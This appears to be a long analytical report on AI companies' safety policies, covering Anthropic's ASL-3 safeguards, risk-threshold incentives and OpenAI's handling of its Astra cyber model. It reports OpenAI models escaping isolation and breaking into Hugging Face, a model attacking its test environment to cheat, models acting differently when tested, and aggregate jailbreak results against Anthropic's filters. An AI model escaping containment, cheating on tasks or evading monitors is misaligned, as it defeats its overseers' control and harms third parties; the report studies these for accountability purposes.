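Some pledges specify when a company will run safety tests rather than what the results must be. A company that tests a model only before release may discover too late that it has been training something dangerous. Models generally become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them, so three companies tied the timing of their tests to increases in that computing power.

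In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during a training run, and at least every three months. This measure counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. If a new technique makes a model as capable as one that would previously have taken twice the computing power, effective compute has doubled even with the same number of chips. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft published that December, required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it was aiming to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training on a finished model.

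If effective compute grew tenfold a year, OpenAI would have to test about every 3.6 months, Anthropic every 7.2 months and Google DeepMind every 9.3 months. If it grew fourfold a year, the intervals would be 6, 12 and 15.5 months. Tying tests to growth makes sense because a company that speeds up has to test more often. But the companies published little evidence that a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in compute was the right trigger for a new test.

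These intervals were precisely defined but almost impossible to check. The companies calculated effective compute themselves, using assumptions about how much each new technique was worth, and did not publish a running total, so outsiders could not tell when a test was due.

Only one miss became public, and it did so because Anthropic disclosed it. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, a delay that could be identified from dates alone, without estimating effective compute. Anthropic said the delay posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe, since three days could matter only if a model was already close to a dangerous threshold and about to be released or put to risky use.

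In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that in some tests it might have got slightly better performance from its models with standard techniques, such as having them reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This could have mattered more than the late testing, because a dangerous-capability test is only useful if the testers try hard to get the most out of the model. If they don't, the model may cross a threshold without anyone noticing, even if the tests are on time. Anthropic judged this risk to be minimal as well, and nobody else was in a position to know. The policy set a number for the interval between tests but not for their quality, so it was a matter of opinion whether the potentially serious failing was a breach, even though the trivial one clearly was.

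None of the three companies has kept its original schedule. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold rule with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly". OpenAI dropped its doubling rule in April 2025 and now tests each frontier model it plans to release, along with other launches that could plausibly reach one of its thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold increase as one of the triggers for a full assessment. It replaced the three-month limit with six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, and the main schedule is now for Risk Reports, due every three to six months.

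The companies had good reasons to drop the multiples. Developers now get much of their progress from training models further on difficult tasks and having them generate more reasoning before they answer, and a ratio of effective compute is a poor guide to how much more dangerous these methods make a model. OpenAI's replacement is in one way easier to check than the original, since anyone can see whether a new model came with test results, but it puts less emphasis on models still in training, which the doubling rule covered explicitly. Google DeepMind's commitment to test "regularly" is weaker, because almost any gap between tests would satisfy it.

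Nobody outside OpenAI or Google DeepMind can tell whether either company ever missed a test under the old rules. The public record would look the same whether they kept to the schedule perfectly or only ran quick tests to meet it.

Suppose Anthropic had instead promised to test every model before release and at least every six months, use a published list of techniques for getting the model's best performance, and report the date of each round of testing. Its three-day delay would not have broken that promise, but skipping a listed technique would have.

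## Did Anthropic's required safeguards draw effort away from other risks?

The pledges about computing power, lying and test intervals seem to have changed little inside the companies that made them, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard changed a lot inside Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required this set of stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model was that dangerous, though the company had not established that it was.

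*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Holden Karnofsky (2026), gives the fullest account of how the requirement affected Anthropic's priorities. Karnofsky argues that it produced real protection against jailbreaks but may have led the company to neglect ordinary security. He has a stake in the matter. He helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the redesign that replaced the old rules in February 2026, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The claim that the old policy achieved something but distorted priorities supports his case for the new one. But he is also partly criticizing himself, because he had urged companies to concentrate on the kind of security he now thinks got too much attention.

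### What the standard required

For deployment, ASL-3 required Anthropic to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities, which in practice meant making it hard to jailbreak. For security, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, from most people who might try to steal them. A thief with the weights could run the model on other computers without Anthropic's filters and monitoring, so the deployment safeguards are much less effective without the security ones. The previous standard, ASL-2, required only that Anthropic train its models to refuse dangerous requests and protect the weights from opportunistic theft.

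Few of these requirements are numerical. Anthropic had to show that outside attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help from the model, but the policy deliberately set no minimum hours of testing and no pass mark. The clearest number is in the security half, which anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the actual share as 5.2 percent, counting "security-adjacent" roles. That is only two people per thousand employees above the bottom of that range, and a slightly stricter definition of "adjacent" might have put the company below it. Anthropic might have been complying narrowly, or it might have been growing fast and only recently hired enough people. Either way, the percentage doesn't show what those people worked on, which is Karnofsky's concern.

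### What the jailbreak requirement produced

To meet the deployment half, Anthropic relied mainly on filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Its researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained two more models on those examples. One screens the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off.

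There is good evidence that the policy caused this work. In a footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) state that they did it as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. They wrote this a year before the company had a redesign to defend. It is harder to know whether Anthropic would have built the filters anyway. Some other companies now have similar filters for biological weapons, which Anthropic (2026) counts as a success of the example it set. But OpenAI also has a threshold that requires strong safeguards against misuse, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what a company would do without a requirement.

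In the first big test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. With a later version of the filters, Claude refused over 95 percent of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. That version raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

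These figures describe two different systems. The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of human attack refused far more harmless requests than the later version, which had an acceptable refusal rate but had been tested only against automated attacks.

When people did attack filters of that design at length, they got through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports 13 serious breaks in 695,000 attempts, defining a serious break as a method that worked on more than five of eight test questions. Four of the methods worked on all eight, and finding one took 27 hours on average. A redesigned filter, which judged each answer together with the question, had 2 serious breaks in 226,000 attempts. That is about half the rate, but with so few breaks the difference could easily be due to chance.

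The newest system has resisted attacks better. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got all eight answers in full detail. It flagged only 0.05 percent of exchanges in real traffic and used a fortieth of the computing power of the redesigned filter. Most of the flagged exchanges were presumably innocent, since few of Claude's users are trying to build weapons. Anthropic therefore seems to have made its filters both stronger and less annoying, which is unusual for a safeguard.

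All of these results come from Anthropic's own researchers. The attackers in the bounty programmes were outsiders with a financial reason to succeed, so the tests are better evidence than a self-assessment by the company. But the programmes may not have attracted the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for a version of the filter between the redesigned one and the newest, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

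A commenter on Karnofsky's post doubts that these safeguards would stop a serious attacker. The commenter estimates that about ten hours of work is enough to jailbreak practically any model, far less than the time it takes to make a biological weapon. The commenter admits thinking about the question for only about five hours, and Anthropic's figures are higher, but the argument would be much the same at 27 hours or even 100.

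I think it is weaker than it looks, though, for a reason that hours don't capture.

The bounty testers sent about 53,000 prompts for every serious break they found. An attacker working at that rate would have many chances to be noticed, because Anthropic also runs slower, more accurate monitoring over past conversations. Jailbreaks also tend to make the model less capable. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one method and 32 percent under another. A novice who can't tell good instructions from bad ones would get much less use out of a model weakened this way. Even so, the filters make misuse harder but don't rule it out.

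Karnofsky credits the policy as much for coordination as for research. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate work the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure cloud companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A published requirement gave a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a reason to press all of them. Theorists in the Carnegie tradition would expect a public threshold to work this way, as something to cite when departments disagree.

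The requirement that Anthropic explain its safeguards also seems to have discouraged changes. The company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and Karnofsky recalls colleagues objecting to proposed changes because they would have to justify the changes in the next update.

### Deep protection on a few topics

Karnofsky is much less sure that the jailbreak work deserved all the energy it got. He says he is "pretty uncertain" about this and concedes that the researchers might have done something better with their time. He also asks whether strong protection on a few topics is worth more than moderate protection on many. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its new filters covered only biological weapons.

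The answer depends on who is attacking. Suppose a filter stops 60 percent of attempts and attempts are independent. Someone who tries five times will get through at least once 92 percent of the time. If the filter stops 99 percent, the figure is 5 percent. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would succeed more often than these figures suggest. Moderate protection is therefore nearly useless against a determined person who needs to succeed only once, but it prevents a lot of casual misuse by people who give up after one refusal. Since ASL-3 was meant to stop determined people from getting help with weapons that could kill thousands, there was a good case for concentrating effort on strong protection.

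In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack roughly 30 organisations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The biological weapons filters did nothing to stop these attacks, but the attacks are not evidence that ASL-3 took effort away from preventing cyberattacks. Hacking is harder to filter because the code an attacker wants often looks like the code a security engineer needs. Anthropic might have had no better defence if it had never written the standard.

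### The worry about ordinary security

Karnofsky thinks the security half of the standard led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which he considers good, and to concentrate on a handful of measures, which he has mixed feelings about. The most prominent was a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weights are very large, so a thief who can only copy them slowly is more likely to be caught. Copying a terabyte of weights at 10 megabytes a second, for example, would take about 28 hours.

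He worries that this focus "may have caused us to underinvest in the 'unsexy' side of security", meaning the many small improvements that protect a company against all sorts of intruders. But he does not name a project that Anthropic delayed or a team that lost staff.

Anthropic's own documents suggest that the required safeguards also improved its ordinary security. Its report on ASL-3 describes more than 100 new controls, and many of them are ordinary good practice, such as blocking unapproved software on laptops and requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. The limits on outgoing data also forced the company to work out how data left its systems, which it says made intrusions easier to detect. In the multitask model's terms, some work on the measured task made the unmeasured task easier. When Anthropic listed the old policy's shortcomings in February 2026, it did not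 include neglect of ordinary security, and it said it had implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs". But it meant the burden on the company's operations, not on other safety work, and a list of 100 controls doesn't show how much attention each one got.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought that even a skilled engineer with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such people, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met this lower bar even without the limits on outgoing data. The second reading matches the version of the policy in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3, which puts "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. Staff must have been confused either before that wording was adopted or despite it.

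If Karnofsky is right about the lower bar, Anthropic spent a lot of effort on a measure that the standard did not require. The problem would then be the standard's vagueness, whereas critics of measurable targets usually complain about precision. With a clearer standard, the security team could have known when it had done enough and could move on to other things.

Even if he is right about the neglect, ordinary security may have been better under ASL-3 than it would have been with no standard. ASL-3 brought in more security staff, who may have done more ordinary security work in total even if they spent a smaller share of their time on it.

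### The 2026 intrusion

Eight months after Karnofsky published his worry, outsiders got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral, a security company founded a few months earlier by four former staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, said in October 2026 that its AI agents had found a way in in under 12 hours. The agents went through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models.

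Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said that the weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude were safe. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Both companies have an interest in how serious the incident sounds. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Cathedral sells security and investors value it at $1.4 billion.

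At first sight, this fits Karnofsky's worry, because the weights were safe while ordinary office software was exposed. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' software. The ASL-3 report did list attacks through suppliers, but as routes to the weights, so a personnel system with no connection to the weights would naturally have ranked low on that list.

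But a company with sensible priorities would also protect its weights better than its salary records, so the same pattern would appear whether or not Anthropic had neglected anything. The weakness is also common. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone. Cathedral has not published results from running the same agents against similar companies without an ASL-3 standard, so there is nothing to compare Anthropic with.

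The intrusion came 17 months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 and eight months after it replaced the old policy, so it had time to correct its priorities or make new mistakes. AI agents had also become much better at hacking, so software that was reasonably safe in May 2025 might not have been by October 2026. The intrusion shows that Anthropic had a weakness in its ordinary security, but it provides almost no evidence that ASL-3 caused that weakness.

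Better evidence would have to come from Anthropic's own records. The company could publish how long it took to fix known security flaws before and after it began preparing for ASL-3, with separate figures for systems that hold model weights and systems that don't. If repairs to office software slowed while repairs to the systems holding weights sped up, that would support Karnofsky's suspicion, much as the drop in completed safety fixes at Texas City was evidence against BP's bonus plan. If both got faster, the new staff had probably made up for the narrower focus.

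## Do companies shade their risk assessments to stay below a threshold?

Anthropic's stricter safeguards applied only once the company had decided that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need them. AI companies generally make this decision about their own models. If crossing a threshold means buying costly safeguards or pausing development, the people who judge whether a model has crossed it have a reason to conclude that it hasn't.

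A company can shade its risk assessment without lying. Suppose it expects to lose 50 units of something it values, such as money or reputation, if it leaves a dangerous model without safeguards. If applying safeguards means losing 5 units, the company is better off applying them whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 10 percent. If the policy instead requires a pause that means losing 40 units, the company is better off pausing only when the chance is above 80 percent. A company that puts the chance at 40 percent would therefore declare the threshold crossed in the first case but not in the second, on the same evidence. If clearer test results had led it to an estimate of 2 percent or 98 percent, it would have made the same decision in both cases.

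The incentive therefore matters most when tests are inconclusive, which they often are. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low, but can't convince others that it is high either. His example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is Claude Opus 4. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a lot of work, including a randomised controlled trial. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough to persuade everyone else that the risk was high.

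### Pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky worries about the thresholds above the one that triggered ASL-3. People at Anthropic generally understood these to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to reach that level of security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something about as drastic. RAND, a research institute, has written that the highest level on its own security scale is not currently possible.

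Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky also thought such a declaration would do the public little good, because outsiders would see a pause based on inconclusive evidence as a false alarm. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. But he added that "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

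This is one insider's testimony, and it supports his case for replacing the old policy. His account of the pressure is still fairly credible, since few companies would want a senior employee to say publicly that their safety assessments were under strain. His statement that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence, because he helped run the system he is judging, and people who shade a judgment usually believe they are being reasonable.

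Williams and Freund describe the same incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They present this as one of Anthropic's justifications for the change, so it doesn't independently confirm Karnofsky's account. The old policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had left its promise to pause in place and relied on this clause to avoid pausing, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot.

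A company under this kind of pressure could interpret ambiguous evidence as reassuring, redefine the threshold or what it requires, or get a better test result without making the model safer. The evidence for each of these responses is quite different.

### Shading the judgment

Judgment matters most when tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, which happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's policy then had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the automated tests for this ability that they were no longer useful for ruling out that the model had it.

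Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it.

The 16 respondents knew the job and used the model for real work, so their opinion is some evidence, and it may well have been right. But they worked for the company that would bear the consequences of a yes, and 16 is a small number. Even if they had been a random sample of the staff, the absence of any yes answers would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues answering yes. Outsiders had no way to repeat the survey.

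Anthropic had little to gain from shading this particular judgment, which is a good reason to doubt that it did. Williams and Freund explain that the main extra duty at AI R&D-4 was to write an "affirmative case", a document showing how the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, which included much of the same material. The pressure Karnofsky describes should be far stronger at a threshold that requires a pause, but for such thresholds the public record contains only his testimony and no specific decision that looks wrong.

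The survey reveals a weakness in the threshold. When testing can no longer rule out a capability, a cautious policy would treat the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic had done for weapons in May 2025. For AI research, it switched to softer evidence, which gave the convenient answer that the threshold had not been crossed. Both decisions are defensible, but a company that can choose its standard of proof after seeing the test results has a lot of freedom to decide whether it has crossed a threshold.

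### Moving the line

Changes to the thresholds themselves are much better documented, because companies publish their policies and outsiders can compare the versions.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, effective 14 May 2025, so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can get, access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later, on 22 May, the company announced that it was activating ASL-3 and declared that it had met the standard.

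The timing matters more if Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could meet only the easier reading of the standard, because under the stricter reading the company would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or release it in breach of its own policy.

Anthropic was plausibly just clarifying a standard that its staff had understood in two different ways. But when a company clarifies an ambiguous promise a week before it comes due, and chooses the reading it can satisfy, that is hard to distinguish from lowering the standard. The change probably didn't make the weights any easier to steal, since the same safeguards would have been in place on 22 May either way. It did remove a reason for Anthropic to keep working on theft by insiders, and it left the public without a clear statement that the company had fallen short of its original aim.

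In February 2026, nineteen days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. It dropped AI R&D-4, the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research, which had been so hard to assess for Opus 4.6. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, which Anthropic had interpreted as achieving two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year. Version 3.0 made that interpretation its only threshold for AI research, so the higher threshold stayed roughly the same.

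Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case for a model that could replace junior researchers, even if the model didn't double the pace of progress. The new policy doesn't require one for such a model, although Anthropic may cover some of the same ground in its Risk Reports. The new policy recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at the higher threshold, but Anthropic doesn't promise to produce one if other companies don't.

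Williams and Freund list several other changes:

- Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyberattacks, and did not explain why. Cyberattacks had never been a formal category, only something the company was assessing.
- It moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.
- It added a new category for sabotage by a model with extensive access to sensitive systems.
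- It used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The policy change therefore suggests that a company will rewrite a demanding threshold before it has to obey it, but it is poor evidence that thresholds make today's models less safe. The escape clause had also become easier to use over time. The first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version required only that another developer be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

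OpenAI also changed its release thresholds when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". This slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model with highly dangerous abilities if it protected the model well enough. The new clause also has conditions, including that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Still, OpenAI's threshold can now depend on what the least careful company in the market releases.

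None of these changes was secret, and some were probably improvements, since the people who wrote the original policies had to guess what dangerous models would look like. Karnofsky complains that people treated the old policy as sacred and saw any loosening as dishonourable. He has a point, but changes are easier to defend when they come long before a model reaches the threshold. Both of Anthropic's came within weeks of a model that raised difficulties under the old wording.

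### Optimising the test

The clearest case of a company optimising for a public test concerns capability, not safety. In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised that it had come second on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

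Meta had said in its announcement that the version was experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) then reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the leaderboard before the launch, so luck probably helped its score. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks.

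Meta's entry shows that a leading company will exploit loose rules when a score matters to its reputation. It is only indirect evidence about safety tests, where companies often have a reason to want low scores instead. On a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a company can lower its model's score to stay below a threshold by testing a version that refuses most of the questions, allowing the model few attempts, or giving it poor tools. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it might have left out some standard techniques for improving its models' results, which shows how easily scores could end up too low, even by accident.

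Some safety benchmarks also reward a company simply for training a larger model. *Safetywashing* identifies them by combining each model's results on standard capability tests into a single capability score, then checking how closely each safety benchmark follows that score. Across dozens of models, the capability score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the capability test results. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, followed the score closely, but resistance to jailbreaks did not.

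Only some safety benchmarks mainly track capability. A company that commits to a higher score on TruthfulQA can keep the promise by making its models more capable, which it was going to do anyway. This doesn't work for tests of dangerous knowledge, because larger models usually have more knowledge of weapons too. A company that keeps scaling up its models will move towards the thresholds on those tests, and can stay below them only by limiting the model, underestimating its abilities or changing the threshold. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a result may be misleading even if everyone at the company is honest.

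There seems to be no documented case of a major AI developer falsifying the result of a safety test. That is mildly reassuring, but the companies hold most of the data, and outside auditors rarely see it. A company also has little need to falsify results if it can choose which evidence to use and change its own thresholds.

### When companies declared a threshold anyway

Companies have several times treated a model as having reached a threshold while the evidence was still unclear, so thresholds don't always lead them to play down their models' abilities. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, for example, it accepted the cost of filters and security controls for a risk that it couldn't demonstrate.

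OpenAI did something similar in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. (Critics dispute whether OpenAI then applied all the safeguards that its framework required.)

In both cases, the company was already building the safeguards it needed to release the model, so its loss from saying yes was closer to 5 than to 40 in the example above. These decisions are good evidence that companies don't always shade their assessments, but weaker evidence of what companies do when saying yes would halt development.

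OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026, when its Astra model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, described the threshold as "extremely high" when OpenAI adopted its 2025 framework, about 16 months before Astra reached it.

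OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

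OpenAI also kept looking for evidence after its usual test became uninformative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical.

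This is much better evidence than a staff survey. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, though, because people can disagree about whether a model could replace a junior researcher, while an attack on a browser either works or doesn't.

### What caused the August pause?

There was another reason for the pause besides Astra's rating. A few weeks earlier, unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the break-in happened during internal tests of hacking ability in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, and Astra was not involved.

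In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company gave both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. It told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, however, OpenAI described its two-week pause in training as having followed the Hugging Face incident. The company's statements make it possible to separate some of the causes:

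| What OpenAI did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | Both reasons on 18 August, but the incident on 1 September |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra's possible Critical rating |
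| Extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August | The need for better safeguards and more evidence of alignment |

The threshold clearly affected how OpenAI handled Astra, but the company might well have paused its other training without it. The incident also put OpenAI under more pressure to be honest about Astra's abilities than a company with no recent accident would face. If OpenAI had rated the model only High and it had then attacked someone so soon after the first breach, the damage to the company would have been enormous.

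OpenAI may have gained something from the rating, because announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is. But the company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August. Its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the runs it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this a fifth of the machine, which is an overstatement because the figure applies only to monitored runs.

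The breach is evidence that companies' risk assessments can be too low. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. That sounds like an honest mistake, and nothing public suggests otherwise. But an outsider couldn't distinguish such a mistake from a low estimate that a company had talked itself into because monitoring was expensive.

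### From rating the model to rating the safeguards

The pressure on a company's judgment continues after it declares that a model has reached a threshold. Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was probably Critical, the same incentives applied to its decision about when the model was safe enough to develop further and to release.

The framework required OpenAI to halt development only until it had specified adequate safeguards, even if they weren't yet in place. OpenAI published a list of new controls within a day of its finding and paused only the Astra work that didn't meet them. If that list counts as specifying the safeguards, the duty to halt ended within a day, and the pauses that followed went further than this narrow reading required.

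On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. Some impressive test results supported this. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, which OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, a model faced an extremely difficult hacking task and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

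Neither result has an agreed pass mark. The model still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the jailbreak requests, though OpenAI has further layers of filters and monitoring, and it limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The company had to decide for itself whether these safeguards were sufficient while a finished product was waiting for release. The decision may have been right, but "sufficiently" leaves far more room for shading than the definition of Critical does.

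Who makes these decisions also matters. The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, but it first rated Astra under the existing definition, and it used the same definition on 7 August and 1 September. This weakens the suspicion that it was changing the rules because a model had reached the highest threshold. Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed its security standard in May 2025 before declaring that it had met it. The changes OpenAI announced were also mostly stricter than the old rules, with more monitoring during training and safeguards that start earlier.

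The rewriting took longer than the pause. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It proposed requiring developers to document their safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as companies do in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

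This approach would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened, a stage that a framework concerned mainly with release did not handle well. A safety case can also address dangers that nobody set a threshold for. But someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and if rejecting it means stopping a training run, that person will face much the same pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic.

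## Do measurable commitments make AI companies easier to hold to account?

An outsider who wants to hold a company to a safety promise has to discover a breach, convince other people that it happened, and make sure the company faces consequences. In the Volkswagen case, university researchers found the breach, and regulators confirmed it and penalized the company. Precise wording helps outsiders find a breach and convince people that it happened, but it doesn't ensure that the company faces consequences.

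### What companies could show for their White House promises

Seven companies made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers bounties to outsiders who find flaws in its systems. They searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where those documents showed that the company had done what it promised.

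Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, got 13. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section puts this average at 22.9 percent, but the scores it describes for individual companies fit 17.)

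The study measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it publicly gets no credit, even though there are good security reasons for saying nothing. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence.

Scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, so press reports that OpenAI had left its Superalignment team short of chips could not have lowered its score. OpenAI got the highest score for a period that included the disbanding of that team. Yes-or-no questions also can't measure how strong a programme is. Only Anthropic got a point for describing a programme against insider threats, but five months after the cut-off it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the security standard it had to meet.

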